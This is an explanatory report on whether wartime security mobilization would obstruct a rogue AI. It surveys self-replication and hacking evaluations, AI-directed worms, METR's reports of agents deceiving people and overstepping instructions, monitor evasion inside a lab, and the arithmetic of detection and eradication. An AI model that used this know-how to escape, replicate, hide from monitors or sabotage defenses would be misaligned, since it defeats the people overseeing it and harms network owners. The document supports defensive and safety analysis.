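# Wartime security and intelligence mobilization as obstacles to rogue AI

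## What is the argument that wartime security would hinder a rogue AI?

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts against the intentions of its developers and operators and outside their control. To keep running, it would need computers, money to pay for more of them, and passwords and accounts that give access to other people's systems, all of which people own and guard. It would also have to get them without being noticed, at least at first, because people who notice an intruder can cut off its machines.

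States that fear each other already divide their networks, check their suppliers, look for spies among their staff and search their own computers for foreign hackers. The argument is that this work, although aimed at human enemies, would also obstruct a rogue AI, making it harder for the AI to hide and grow in a world at war, or close to it, than in a relaxed one. A rogue AI might succeed in either world, but the argument would still hold if success took longer or left more traces in the mobilized one.

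### An ordinary break-in

Suppose the office manager of a small parts supplier uses the same password for a shopping site and for work email. Thieves steal the shopping site's password list, and months later someone tries the password on the supplier's login page. The page does not require a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone (multi-factor authentication), so the stranger gets in. Break-ins like this are common, and AI has made them easier. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes a low-skilled attacker who in February 2026 used several commercial AI services and credentials stolen in earlier incidents to get into devices with weak passwords and no multi-factor authentication.

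The intruder moves from the manager's mailbox to the file server and then to payroll. Security staff call this lateral movement, the spread from the first compromised machine to others. Network segmentation, dividing a network so that access to one part does not give access to the rest, would stop or slow it. A careful intruder brings no malicious program and instead uses the remote-login and administration tools that the company's technicians use every day. This is called living off the land, and it makes anomaly detection, the flagging of activity that departs from a system's normal pattern, harder because the activity looks normal. Staff can also look for intruders without waiting for an alarm, which is called threat hunting. The time between entry and discovery is called the dwell time.

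Some intruders get in without a password, either by using a zero-day, which is a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it, or by going through a supplier. The parts company's larger customers may therefore practice supply-chain vetting, which means checking the makers of hardware, software and services before relying on them. Attribution is establishing who or what carried out an attack. If an attack is traced to agents of a hostile intelligence service, counterintelligence is the work of finding, blocking or exploiting them.

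Keeping an intruder out, detecting one and removing one are separate tasks. A company can have good defenses and still not know who is already inside its network. It can also detect an intruder and close one compromised account but miss two others. Eradication means removing every foothold, which is usually much more work than detecting one.

If the intruder were a rogue AI instead of a human, removal would change the most. A trained AI model consists of its weights, a large file of numbers, and anyone with the file and enough processor time can run the model. An AI self-replicates when it copies its weights and supporting software to another machine and runs there. A human hacker still exists after a company throws them off its network. A rogue AI whose only copy ran on the supplier's server would be gone once it was removed, but one with copies at fifty companies would have lost very little.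 To eradicate it, defenders would have to remove it from all fifty, and the companies would have to know that they were looking for the same thing.

A rogue AI could also begin inside the company that developed it. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, defines a rogue deployment as a set of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Such a deployment can run on the developer's own machines, and METR judged that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start one.

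### Rivalry, mobilization and war

In peacetime rivalry, states spy on each other, but companies mostly decide for themselves how much protection to buy. Security mobilization is the increase in defensive, counterintelligence and offensive cyber effort that rivalry or war brings about. It requires money, staff and often legal compulsion, but it can happen without fighting, so "wartime security" is a loose name for it. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Lock Down the Labs* (2024) gives an example from the early history of the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, the physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues to stop publishing their fission research so that Nazi Germany could not use it. Most refused because secrecy went against their instincts as scientists. They gave way as the military stakes became clear, and secrecy had taken hold by the fall of 1940, more than a year before the United States entered the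 war.

In open war, defenders also face an enemy who attacks every day. This gives them practice and a strong motive, but they may lose technicians, electricity and network connections, so more effort does not always make them more secure. The argument therefore applies better to mobilization than to the fighting itself.

### The premises

The argument needs four premises.

1. Rivalry between states raises the effort that governments and companies put into security, and mobilization and war raise it further.
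2. The extra effort reaches the systems that a rogue AI would need.
3. Measures that people designed against human enemies also work against software acting on its own.
4. The gain exceeds what the same mobilization adds in attack tools and secrecy.

Rivalry alone does not raise security effort, because someone has to pay for the precautions and accept the delay. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, calls this a tragedy of the commons. A precaution that slows one laboratory by 10% hurts it against its competitors, although the country would be better off if every laboratory accepted the same delay. Aschenbrenner expects the US government to solve this problem by demanding a security crackdown. The premise that rivalry raises security effort would be supported if budgets, clearances and binding rules grew with tension, provided one could separate that growth from the ordinary response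 to crime. Laboratories dropping precautions to stay ahead of a rival would be evidence against it.

Rivalry may lead a laboratory to guard better against spies but spend less time checking whether its own AI can be trusted. The premise would then be true as worded, but a rogue AI would still have become more likely. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that competition creates pressure to develop AI far beyond human ability before adequate means of controlling it exist. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds that competition can both strengthen and weaken caution. Geopolitical competition brings the state closer to the governance of leading models and tightens controls, but mistrust blocks credible verification and reciprocal hacking makes the arrangement more fragile.

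Wartime security would have to protect the systems an intruder targets, and those depend on what the intruder wants. A spy usually wants a particular secret and has to go where it is. A rogue AI that needs processors could take them from a university, a small hosting firm or a careless company, so hardening the defense ministry would not affect it much. Stronger protection at cloud providers, banks and minor suppliers, especially the worst defended, would be evidence that the effort reaches the right systems. AI laboratories matter too, since they hold both the weights and very large amounts of compute. In early 2026, many laboratories still had security closer to that of a university or a startup, according to participants in a discussion of cyber risk reported by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS 2026). The participants thought this left the companies open to outside intrusion,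 insiders and undetected compromises. Rivalry between the United States and China was already well advanced, so rivalry short of mobilization had evidently not been enough to secure the laboratories.

The premise that these measures also work against software looks strongest for technical barriers. A login page that requires a code from a phone requires it from people and programs alike, and a segmented network restricts the movement of both. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) reports that security experts think established controls and policy choices can largely contain the risk. US agencies have started to adapt such measures for rogue AI agents. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) describes ten voluntary practices from the national standards institute, the civilian cybersecurity agency and the National Security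 Agency, which cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting.

Other officials are less confident. *AI could breach government and business defenses in months, not years* (Regan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 an alliance of intelligence agencies warned that AI models able to overwhelm government and business defenses were months away. Detection in particular may work less well against a rogue AI. GAO describes an attacker who in June 2026 had several AI agents test malicious code against different security products to find versions that escaped them. A rogue AI could run the same tests for its own purposes. Some of a mobilized state's other measures, such as threats of prison, background checks and offers to defectors, work only on people because they rely on fear, debt, family or conscience. Real incidents are the best evidence on these questions, and some has been available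 since AI agents carried out an attack in July 2026.

The last premise is the hardest to test because the gains and losses have no common measure. A state that mobilizes trains more attackers as well as more defenders. Its hackers may keep a zero-day for use against the enemy, which leaves the flaw open on everybody's computers, including those a rogue AI might target. Its agencies may classify signs of an intrusion that a bank or hospital needs to see. Evidence that intruders are detected sooner and flaws are fixed faster during periods of tension would support the argument. Cases in which state-made hacking tools leaked, or in which defenders found an intruder and blamed the wrong enemy, would weaken it.

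### Who has argued what

The four premises come from several debates, and none of the writers closest to this argument makes all of it. Aschenbrenner's essay comes closest. He predicts that rivalry will force a security crackdown, and he calls security "the first line of defense against uncontrolled or misaligned AI systems". The measures he lists include data centers with no connection to outside networks, vetted and monitored staff, and a rule that several people must approve before any code runs. These measures apply to AI laboratories and the clusters that run their models, so they would make it harder for an AI to get out but do little to secure the computers it would find outside. He is also mainly worried about theft by China.

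In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Hendrycks, the former Google head Schmidt and Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, start from the interests that rivals share. They expect great powers to deter one another from a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. They also propose nonproliferation. Neither the United States nor China gains if advanced chips or the weights of dangerous models reach "rogue actors", however hostile the two countries are to each other, so both have reason to track the chips and guard the weights.

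By rogue actors the paper mostly means terrorists, so applying it to rogue AI is an extension. The extension is reasonable as far as it goes, because a government that knew where every advanced chip was and who was using it would have a better chance of noticing an unknown user. But the paper also supports the opposite view. It expresses doubt that any laboratory can realistically keep out a superpower's spies, and its system of deterrence depends on rivals being able to reach each other's projects. An AI with the skills of a first-rate intelligence service could presumably use the same openings. The paper also acknowledges that competition weakens safeguards.

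*Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, the US nuclear weapons laboratory, considers the rogue AI itself as an enemy. Generous, Cook and Pruet point out that deterrence needs an adversary who perceives threats, weighs consequences and changes course to avoid punishment. An uncontrolled AI may do none of this. Once it could replicate, manipulate information and secure its own compute, sanctions, legal liability and even military force might lose their effect on it. The researchers think such a system may be unlikely to emerge in the near term, but they find that US defense has no clear posture for it.

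This is an objection to relying on threats, but much of wartime security works whether or not the adversary is afraid. Generous and colleagues recommend measures close to ordinary mobilization: disciplined monitoring, an isolated machine for studying rogue AI, tighter operational security, and response teams with resources in place beforehand. Their reason for tighter security complicates the argument, however. Developers train AI on the practices that defenders use to detect malicious behavior and on the public discussion of how to counter it, which they compare to handing an adversary one's war plans. Human spies are seldom taught so much about the methods used to catch them.

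Rivalry might also help by keeping several independent powers in existence. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, from Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania's center for global affairs, argues that even a perfect intelligence would not win wars easily, because its opponents would adapt. However, it discusses armies equipped with AI, and an army can adapt more easily to an enemy it can see than to one it does not know it has. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes a similar argument about AI takeover in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He was responding to a scenario in which a misaligned AI kills almost everyone by about 2030, and he objected that the leading AI in it improves rapidly while everyone else's defenses do not. A takeover becomes much less certain if local authorities run their own defenses and the AI cannot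 hack all of them at once.

Buterin is wary of mobilization, however. He names military-adjacent actors as the primary source of risk, and warns that a powerful AI could subvert top-down defenses and use them to attack. He prefers making targets hard to hit over hunting for attackers, while a mobilized state does both. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, shares this preference but doubts that hardening targets is always possible. His example is murder, which societies deal with by catching murderers because they cannot put everyone in body armor.

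Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the original scenario, has a more serious objection about who builds the defenses. If a company and its government trust a misaligned AI, they will ask it to help build them, and it can work hard on every project except the few that would stop it. The researcher Tom Davidson replied that human experts could draw up their own list of promising defenses and look for suspicious gaps. Kokotajlo expected such gaps, but thought the company's employees could not tell whether they came from malice or from a reasonable difference over priorities. He also thought those who suspected malice would not persuade enough of their colleagues. Perhaps the strongest point in favor of rivalry in this exchange is that a hostile state would not be using the same AI, but that state would need a trustworthy AI of its own. Lukas Finnveden, another participant, thought that several misaligned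 superintelligences with no aligned one among them would probably cooperate against humanity and share the gains.

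## What would a rogue AI need, and how much can current systems get for themselves?

To last outside its developer's control, a rogue AI would need its weights or a running copy of itself, processors to run on, money or stolen credentials to get more processors, a way to keep its hold on machines it reaches, and concealment. This list is adapted from *RepliBench*, a set of tests that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in 2025. AISI treats concealment as part of keeping a hold on machines, but this report separates the two because different people stand in the way of each.

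### The needs and who guards them

Companies that sell access to their leading models keep the weights on their own servers, so a rogue AI trying to copy them would first have to get past the developer's security staff. Anthropic and OpenAI require two users to approve access to the weights, according to *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a video from 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit that covers AI risk. An AI agent working with one employee's permissions would therefore need another user's approval. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download, so a rogue AI built on one of these models could get a fresh copy of itself from a public website.

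An AI could run its weights on processors rented from a cloud provider, but it would need a working phone number, an email address and a means of payment to sign up. It could also take over someone else's machine, where the obstacle is whoever administers it. A government can impose strict rules on a few large cloud providers far more easily than on everyone who owns a suitable server.

Renting servers takes money. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao et al., 2026) says that for an AI to support itself, its expected revenue over some period must at least equal its costs (E[R] ≥ C), which include running the model, renting servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. One model the paper cites costs about a dollar an hour to run in some configurations, or $168 a week. The paper also cites an agent that reportedly earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts, which would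 just cover that cost. Other attempts at honest work have gone worse. In a test that 80,000 Hours describes, Claude Opus 4.7 was given $5,000, four days of internet access and an instruction to make as much money as possible, and in four runs it made nothing.

Banks are an obstacle even to an AI that earns well, because they have to check who their customers are. Cryptocurrency avoids this check at the point of payment, since whoever holds the key to a wallet controls the funds, and some sellers of computing accept it. An AI could also steal money, but how much it could spend would depend on how much exchanges and investigators managed to freeze. With stolen credentials, it might not need money, because it could use an account that someone else pays for. The account owner's IT staff or whoever reads the bill might then notice and cut off its access.

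An AI running on a single rented machine is vulnerable however much money it has, because the provider can close the account. Qu and colleagues argue that it escapes this dependence only when it starts new copies faster than people take old ones down. Those people would be company incident responders and cloud providers' abuse teams, probably with help from the police.

Concealment slows takedowns. The obstacle to concealment is a loose collection of people, including network monitoring staff, accountants who query odd invoices, and programmers who review each other's code. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, AISI's general security monitoring and the maintainer of an open-source project between them stopped test agents that had invented false identities.

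### From separate skills to the whole sequence

AISI first tested these skills one at a time. RepliBench contains 20 evaluations, which AISI ran in a sealed environment, with simulated payment companies and cloud providers where possible. The best of the first seven models tested had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 evaluations, and on 9 when given the hardest versions. The models navigated cloud providers' websites, handled cryptocurrency payments and persuaded some simulated people to give them money. They all failed the bank-style identity check, although AISI expected better image generation to let models pass it soon.

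In December 2025 AISI reported a steep rise in success rates. On 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 had succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The 60% figure is an average over separate, simplified tasks, not the chance of a real escape, which requires an AI to do all of them in order without anyone noticing. As an illustration, if an escape took five steps and each had an independent 60% chance, all five would succeed about 8% of the time, though real steps are not independent and an AI can often retry. The models were weakest at the later stages, copying themselves onto new machines and keeping access to them. AISI thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

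*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a review by Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (October 2026), is more cautious still. It graded studies by how well they measured what they set out to measure and whether their results would hold in the real world. It rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative" because the two studies it assessed had conflicting results. But it considered only systems available up to mid-2025, and the strongest results are newer.

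The most direct of these came in May 2026 from Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested the whole sequence in more than 1,000 runs. They told an AI agent to break into a named server, find login details there and install a working copy of a model, and then did not intervene. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered a question. The open-weight models, all from the Chinese Qwen family, copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed a Qwen model instead.

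| Model | What it copied | Working copies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Itself | 0 of 25 runs | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 4 of 31 | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 9 of 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 | 33% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 85 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 | 33% |
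| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 | 81% |

These figures exclude runs in which the model refused the task. Some models refused often (Qwen3.5-122B refused 77 times out of 124), but refusals were inconsistent, and anyone with an open model's weights can train it to stop refusing.

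The models usually failed after breaking in. Claude Opus 4 took full control of the server in all 36 of its runs but produced a working copy in only two. Qwen3.5-122B took control in 64% of the runs in which it cooperated and produced a working copy in 19%. It mostly failed after taking control, when it lost track of a long task or a large file transfer timed out. This fits AISI's finding that copying was the weak stage. The success rate of Anthropic's models rose from 6% to 81% in nine months, which suggests that the weakness was temporary.

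Air and colleagues also let the copies go on to replicate themselves. They rented four machines, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on the first. It broke into the second machine and installed a copy of itself there. That copy did the same to the third machine, and the copy on the third did the same to the fourth, each time through a different flaw. The three hops took 2 hours and 41 minutes, after which the researchers ended the experiment. One chain is not enough to estimate a success rate, but in the laboratory version, which used the larger Qwen3.5-122B, the second hop succeeded in 9% of runs and the third in 6%.

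The researchers had made the targets easy. Each server ran a web application with one simple flaw and kept its login details where real applications rarely keep them. None had the defensive layers of an ordinary company server, such as limits on repeated requests or software that detects intruders. The researchers also told the agent where each target was and made sure the target had suitable processors and enough disk space. Air and colleagues think the main difficulty for a real self-replicating AI would probably be finding servers like these, reachable and weakly protected, on the open internet.

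A second study partly removes that difficulty. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm, a program that spreads by copying itself from machine to machine, directed by an open-weight model. Only machines with powerful processors had to run the model. The others, including small connected devices, sent queries to those machines and extended the worm's reach. In 15 week-long trials on an isolated network of 33 machines, the worm gained administrator control of an average of 23.1 machines and copied itself to an average of 20.4, or 61.8% of the network. By reading published warnings, it also exploited three flaws that became public after the model was trained. Individual attacks often failed, but the surviving copies continued to attack. People designed this worm to spread, so the study is evidence of what a model can do with good supporting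 software, but not of whether a model would start a worm unprompted.

### No defenders in the tests

Guan and colleagues gave every machine at least one exploitable flaw, and nobody was defending the network. They acknowledge that they did not test whether the worm could evade active monitoring. Measuring the effect of hardening would require running the same model against the same network with the defenses off and then on. Neither study included the run with defenses on, so an 81% success rate against an open server could fall to 70% against a hardened one, or to almost zero.

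The failures in these tests are little help in predicting how an agent would do on a defended network, because they came mostly from the agent's own mistakes and not from anything a defender did. An agent on an undefended network can also fail twenty times and keep trying, whereas on a watched network the first failure might bring a technician to investigate.

As a rough calculation, if each attempt by a copy succeeds with probability *p* and the copy makes *n* attempts before someone removes it, it leaves *n* × *p* successors on average. The population grows only if this is more than one. At the 33% success rate that Qwen3.6-27B achieved, four attempts are enough. If hardening cut the rate to 1%, a copy would need more than 100. Air and colleagues put one replication at 30 to 60 minutes and cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intruder. At an hour per attempt, a copy could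 make 240 attempts in ten days, so cutting the success rate to 1% would stop the spread only if defenders also found and removed each copy within about four days. The calculation favors the AI by assuming that suitable targets never run out and that nobody notices failed attempts, but it suggests that hardening and detection have to improve together.

AISI's newer tests have the same gap. In May 2026, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second simulated attack, which no model had managed before, in 3 of 10. By August, open-weight models were about seven months behind the leaders on the 32-step attack, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, so a skill that developers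 can restrict today may soon be available in weights that anyone can download. In both simulations, the attacker starts with a foothold inside the network. AISI noted in July that the simulations have no active defenders or defensive software, and that agents are not penalized for setting off alerts. AISI is now adding active defenses to its tests.

One hint from a defended system comes from AISI, whose staff spent two weeks using leading models to search a test version of the institute's own research platform for weaknesses. They found a previously unknown error in its cloud setup that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. People directed the search and had no need to hide it, so it is poor evidence about an AI acting alone. It does show that a competent security team can overlook a serious weakness, and that the same models can help the team fix it before an attacker finds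 it. Uuk and colleagues warn that responsible researchers may never be able to run fully realistic tests of the most dangerous abilities. Nobody should release a self-replicating AI against a working hospital, but a test on a laboratory network with real defenders would be more practical.

### An AI that stays inside its developer

AI companies do have defenders on their own networks, so METR's Frontier Risk Report is useful here, although METR assessed risk and did not compare defenses. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and to private information about how the companies used and monitored AI agents. The rogue deployments that METR thought plausible in February and March 2026 were small, and agents could not have made them highly robust. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents could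 not have hidden a deployment of significant size from an active company investigation, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

METR had in mind an agent that wants extra processors simply to help it with a task. Agents facing hard tasks routinely overstepped their instructions or deceived people to finish, or to appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme steps to gain lasting power.

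The agents lacked stealth. A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic role-playing a misaligned model. He assembled 16 plans that would evade the company's monitoring and 16 that would not, and Anthropic's best internal models scored near chance at telling them apart. 80,000 Hours reports his estimate that a misaligned model would get caught within days, or at most weeks, if it tried to achieve anything substantial. It might prepare for later sabotage before then, but he expected the company to find and reverse most of that work.

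With modest effort he could disable or fool the monitors, but METR believes they would have caught him almost immediately if they had also covered his notes and brainstorming. Developers can read the equivalent in their most advanced models, which need to reason in ordinary language to do hard tasks. Few spy-catchers have this advantage, and developers lose it once a copy is running on machines they do not control.

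Any company that gave METR access could have withdrawn without public notice before approving the use of its private information, and could redact what it had supplied. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions, partly to preserve its relations with the companies. The assessment describes the models of early 2026, and METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

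A rogue AI that stays inside the company that developed it starts with most of what it needs. It runs on the company's processors under an employee's account, at the company's expense, so it doesn't need money. It also doesn't need its own copy of the weights as long as the company keeps running the model. Its main difficulty is staying hidden, because one organization holds all the logs and can shut everything down. An escaped AI has to obtain each resource itself, and a different party controls each one. But once it has copies in several countries, no single organization can see them all.

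Security mobilization would require different measures in these two cases. A handful of companies would have to monitor the internal AI more closely and narrow its permissions, which a determined government could demand fairly quickly. Obstructing the escaped AI would require better security at thousands of organizations, many of which have never thought of themselves as targets. An internal AI can also become an escaped one by copying its weights outside the company, so a rule that two people must approve access to the weights helps protect those organizations too.

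## How do security measures stop, slow or expose an intruder?

According to CISA, the US agency that helps defend civilian government networks, nearly every intruder has to run commands on a first machine, open a channel to the outside, arrange a way back in, gain higher privileges and use stolen credentials to move further into the network. A rogue AI breaking into a company would have to do most of this too. Some security measures prevent one of these steps, some only slow it down, and others only keep a record of it that somebody may read.

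### Barriers

Before any of these steps, a careful customer vets its supply chain by asking who owns each supplier, who can change its software and how it tests updates. The customer may also accept only updates with a digital signature, which proves that the file came from the supplier unaltered. Governments sometimes ban foreign suppliers.

These checks work better against a dishonest supplier than against an honest one that has been infiltrated. In 2020 hackers, whom the US government later identified as Russian intelligence, put malicious code into several versions of Orion, a network-management product from the American company SolarWinds. A customer who had checked SolarWinds's ownership would have found nothing wrong. CISA's *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* describes how the hackers used the code to enter government agencies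 and companies, then bypassed multi-factor authentication and moved into Microsoft cloud systems by compromising the services that authenticate users.

Segmentation divides a network into zones and restricts the connections between them, which makes lateral movement, an intruder's spread from one machine to another, harder. In an older network, a firewall guards the edge and machines inside can mostly reach one another. CISA's *Microsegmentation in Zero Trust* (2025) says this design is no longer effective and recommends planning on the assumption that intruders are already inside. To segment a network, administrators choose a group of resources to protect, identify the connections those resources need, and enforce rules that allow only those connections. A payroll server might then accept connections from the payroll clerks' computers but refuse them from the parts catalog, so an intruder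 who had taken over the catalog could not reach the server directly. Microsegmentation uses smaller zones, sometimes as small as one application.

The best evidence on these barriers comes from CISA's red teams, staff who attack an organization with its permission to test it. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes a test of about three months at an infrastructure company, in which the team gained the ability to enter nearly any machine in the company's Windows network. The team found no path to the network that held the industrial equipment, although it could tamper with data that came from there. At another infrastructure organization, CISA and the US Coast Guard found that an ordinary user on an office workstation could connect directly to the industrial control segment. That organization had also divided its network, but had set up the restrictions incorrectly.

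Zero trust goes further and checks each request to use a resource, even if it comes from inside the network. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), the standard guidance from the US standards institute NIST, compares the older approach to an airport, where passengers pass one checkpoint and then walk freely around the departure area. Zero trust moves the checkpoint as close as possible to each resource. When an employee asks to open a database, a gateway holds the request while a program called the policy engine decides whether to approve it. The decision can depend on the account, the state of the device, the location, the hour and the user's past behavior. If the engine approves, the gateway opens a session with that database only, and it can end the session if something changes.

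A stolen password is less useful to an intruder under this arrangement, but it can still give some access. Rose and colleagues point out that an intruder with the credentials and laptop of a human resources employee may still get into the employee database, because that employee is allowed to. An intruder can also approve any request by taking control of the policy engine, or stop the whole organization from working by knocking it offline. Coverage is rarely complete, and Rose and colleagues expect most organizations to run a mixture of old and new designs.

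In May 2021 the White House ordered US civilian agencies to adopt zero trust, and a January 2022 memorandum required them to isolate their systems so that an intruder in one could not easily reach others. In early 2023 a CISA red team attacked a large civilian agency without warning its defenders. The team took over a group of servers running the Solaris operating system through an unpatched web server. It could not get from there into the agency's Windows network because it had no Windows credentials.

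So the team emailed employees who dealt with the public, and one of them opened a malicious file. The team then found a list of passwords left on a shared drive by a former employee. Two of the listed accounts had very wide powers and passwords unchanged for more than eight years. The agency's identity-management product blocked two common ways of reusing captured credentials, but the team got around it, partly by using accounts that the agency had never enrolled. The team took over the whole Windows network and then got into a partner organization. CISA judged the agency's network segmentation insufficient a year after the government had made segmentation compulsory. Legal requirements are what mobilization can add fastest, but this case suggests they are weak evidence that the work has been done.

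### Ways of finding an intruder

Anomaly detection tries to catch intruders who have passed the barriers. CISA (2024), guidance written with the NSA, the FBI and allied agencies, describes how to set it up against intruders who "live off the land", meaning they use tools already on the system. Defenders first collect detailed logs and store them where an intruder cannot alter them. They then use the logs to work out a baseline of normal activity, which for an administrator would include the usual tools, commands, working hours and machines. Software compares new activity with the baseline and raises an alarm when the two differ enough.

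This worked at the infrastructure company, where the red team had stolen a key that opened many servers. The defenders discovered one compromised machine because someone was using the key at unusual times and for unusually long. It failed badly at the federal agency. A fault in one of the team's programs sent 8 gigabytes of traffic out of the network in a single afternoon, and the agency's tools did not flag it. Other security software there did catch several of the team's programs, but staff did not always read its alerts as part of their daily routine. The team could also read some of the detection rules from the machines it had taken over, so it knew where it could put files without triggering those rules.

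A patient intruder can also change its behavior so gradually that the detector comes to treat the new behavior as normal. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) lists this among the known weaknesses of anomaly detection.

Threat hunting begins with a guess about what an intruder might be doing. A hunter might suppose that someone is moving between workstations with an administrator's password, work out what traces that would leave, and search the logs for them. Hunting is most useful against an intruder who has settled in and sets off no alarms, but it can find only what the logs contain. When CISA and the Coast Guard hunted through the infrastructure organization mentioned above, they found no sign of an intruder. But they could not look for every technique on their list, because the workstations did not send their logs to the central system,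 the logs left out the details of the commands people typed, and the organization did not keep them long enough. The hunt could therefore have missed an intruder using valid accounts.

The hunters did find administrator passwords stored in plain text and shared among many workstations. This weakness would have been as useful to a rogue AI as to the hackers they were looking for. A hunt can therefore make a network safer even when no intruder is present.

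### False alarms, in peace and war

Suppose a company's systems record 10 million events a day, such as logins and file transfers, and 100 of them are hostile. Its detector flags 99% of the hostile events and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. These numbers are illustrative, and both rates sound good. The company would nevertheless get about 10,000 false alarms a day and 99 true ones. The chance that any given alarm is real is

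(100 × 0.99) ÷ (100 × 0.99 + 9,999,900 × 0.001) ≈ 0.01.

Checking every alarm, at ten minutes each, would take about 210 people working eight-hour shifts. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would remove 9,000 false alarms a day, while a detector that caught every hostile event would add one true alarm.

Axelsson made the same argument about a small office network with a million log records and two intrusions a day. Even a detector that missed nothing needed a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson also cited studies of power station and mill operators, which suggested that most have lost faith in an alarm by the time half its signals are false.

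The calculation is somewhat too pessimistic because it treats each event separately. A real intrusion produces many events, and defenders need to recognize only one, or notice several weak signs from the same account. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every alarm is expensive but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless, and proposes rules for how long to wait before responding. Waiting avoids disrupting honest users whose odd logins never recur, but gives a fast intruder more time.

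War would change the numbers. Every case in the table has the same company and the same 10 million events as before, and a rogue AI is assumed to cause ten of the hostile events.

| Situation (illustrative) | Hostile events a day | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Alarms caused by the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peacetime | 100 | 99 | 10,000 | 1% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Ten times the attacks | 1,000 | 990 | 10,000 | 9% | 1 in 1,100 |
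| A hundred times the attacks | 10,000 | 9,900 | 9,990 | 50% | 1 in 2,000 |
| Peacetime, with a tenth of the false alarms | 100 | 99 | 1,000 | 9% | 1 in 110 |

If attacks increase a hundredfold, half the alarms are real, so staff have good reason to take them seriously. But the human enemy causes nearly all the additional true alarms, and staff must search through twice as many alarms to find the few the AI caused. War could also raise the false-alarm rate by changing what normal activity looks like, since employees who have fled a city log in from unusual places at unusual hours. Axelsson mentions that people who defeat burglar alarms have an old rule to try while the building is in normal use, because the guards are then used to false alarms. Constant cyberattacks on a country would give a rogue AI there similar cover.

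Better detectors would help more than a greater number of attacks would. The last row of the table has the same share of real alarms as the second, but only about a tenth as many alarms to check. If mobilization paid for that improvement, or for many more analysts, the benefit could outweigh the effect of the added attacks. Software can also sort alarms without the fatigue that affects analysts, as in the AI-assisted detection at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in 2026. Some responses also work without knowing who set off which alarm. If a company resets every password because of a foreign spy, it also locks out a rogue AI that was using one of them.

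### Noticing and eradicating

How long an intruder stays hidden depends on how often defenders get a real chance to find it. In the simplest model, the detection rate *r* is the same every day, so the probability of staying hidden for *T* days is exp(−*rT*), and discovery takes 1/*r* days on average. As an illustration, if discovery takes 300 days on average, the intruder has a probability of about 0.90 of staying hidden for 30 days. If discovery takes 10 days on average, that probability falls to about 0.05.

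Real detection rates are not constant. Intruders are easier to find while they are moving around and stealing things, and one that stays inactive may get harder to find as old logs disappear. The federal agency in the CISA test kept some logs for only 60 to 90 days. Real dwell times also vary widely, reaching years in some of the Chinese intrusions into US infrastructure. But the model shows how much defenders gain from faster detection, which mobilization might plausibly bring about.

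The gain is much smaller against an intruder with many footholds. Suppose an intruder has 100 footholds, and defenders find each one independently after ten days on average. After 30 days, each has a 5% chance of surviving, so defenders will have found about 95 and will almost certainly know about the intrusion. But the probability that at least one foothold survives is 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99.4%. On average, defenders find the first after about two and a half hours and the last after about 52 days, assuming the intruder adds no new ones. A single surviving copy of a rogue AI could start replacing the others.

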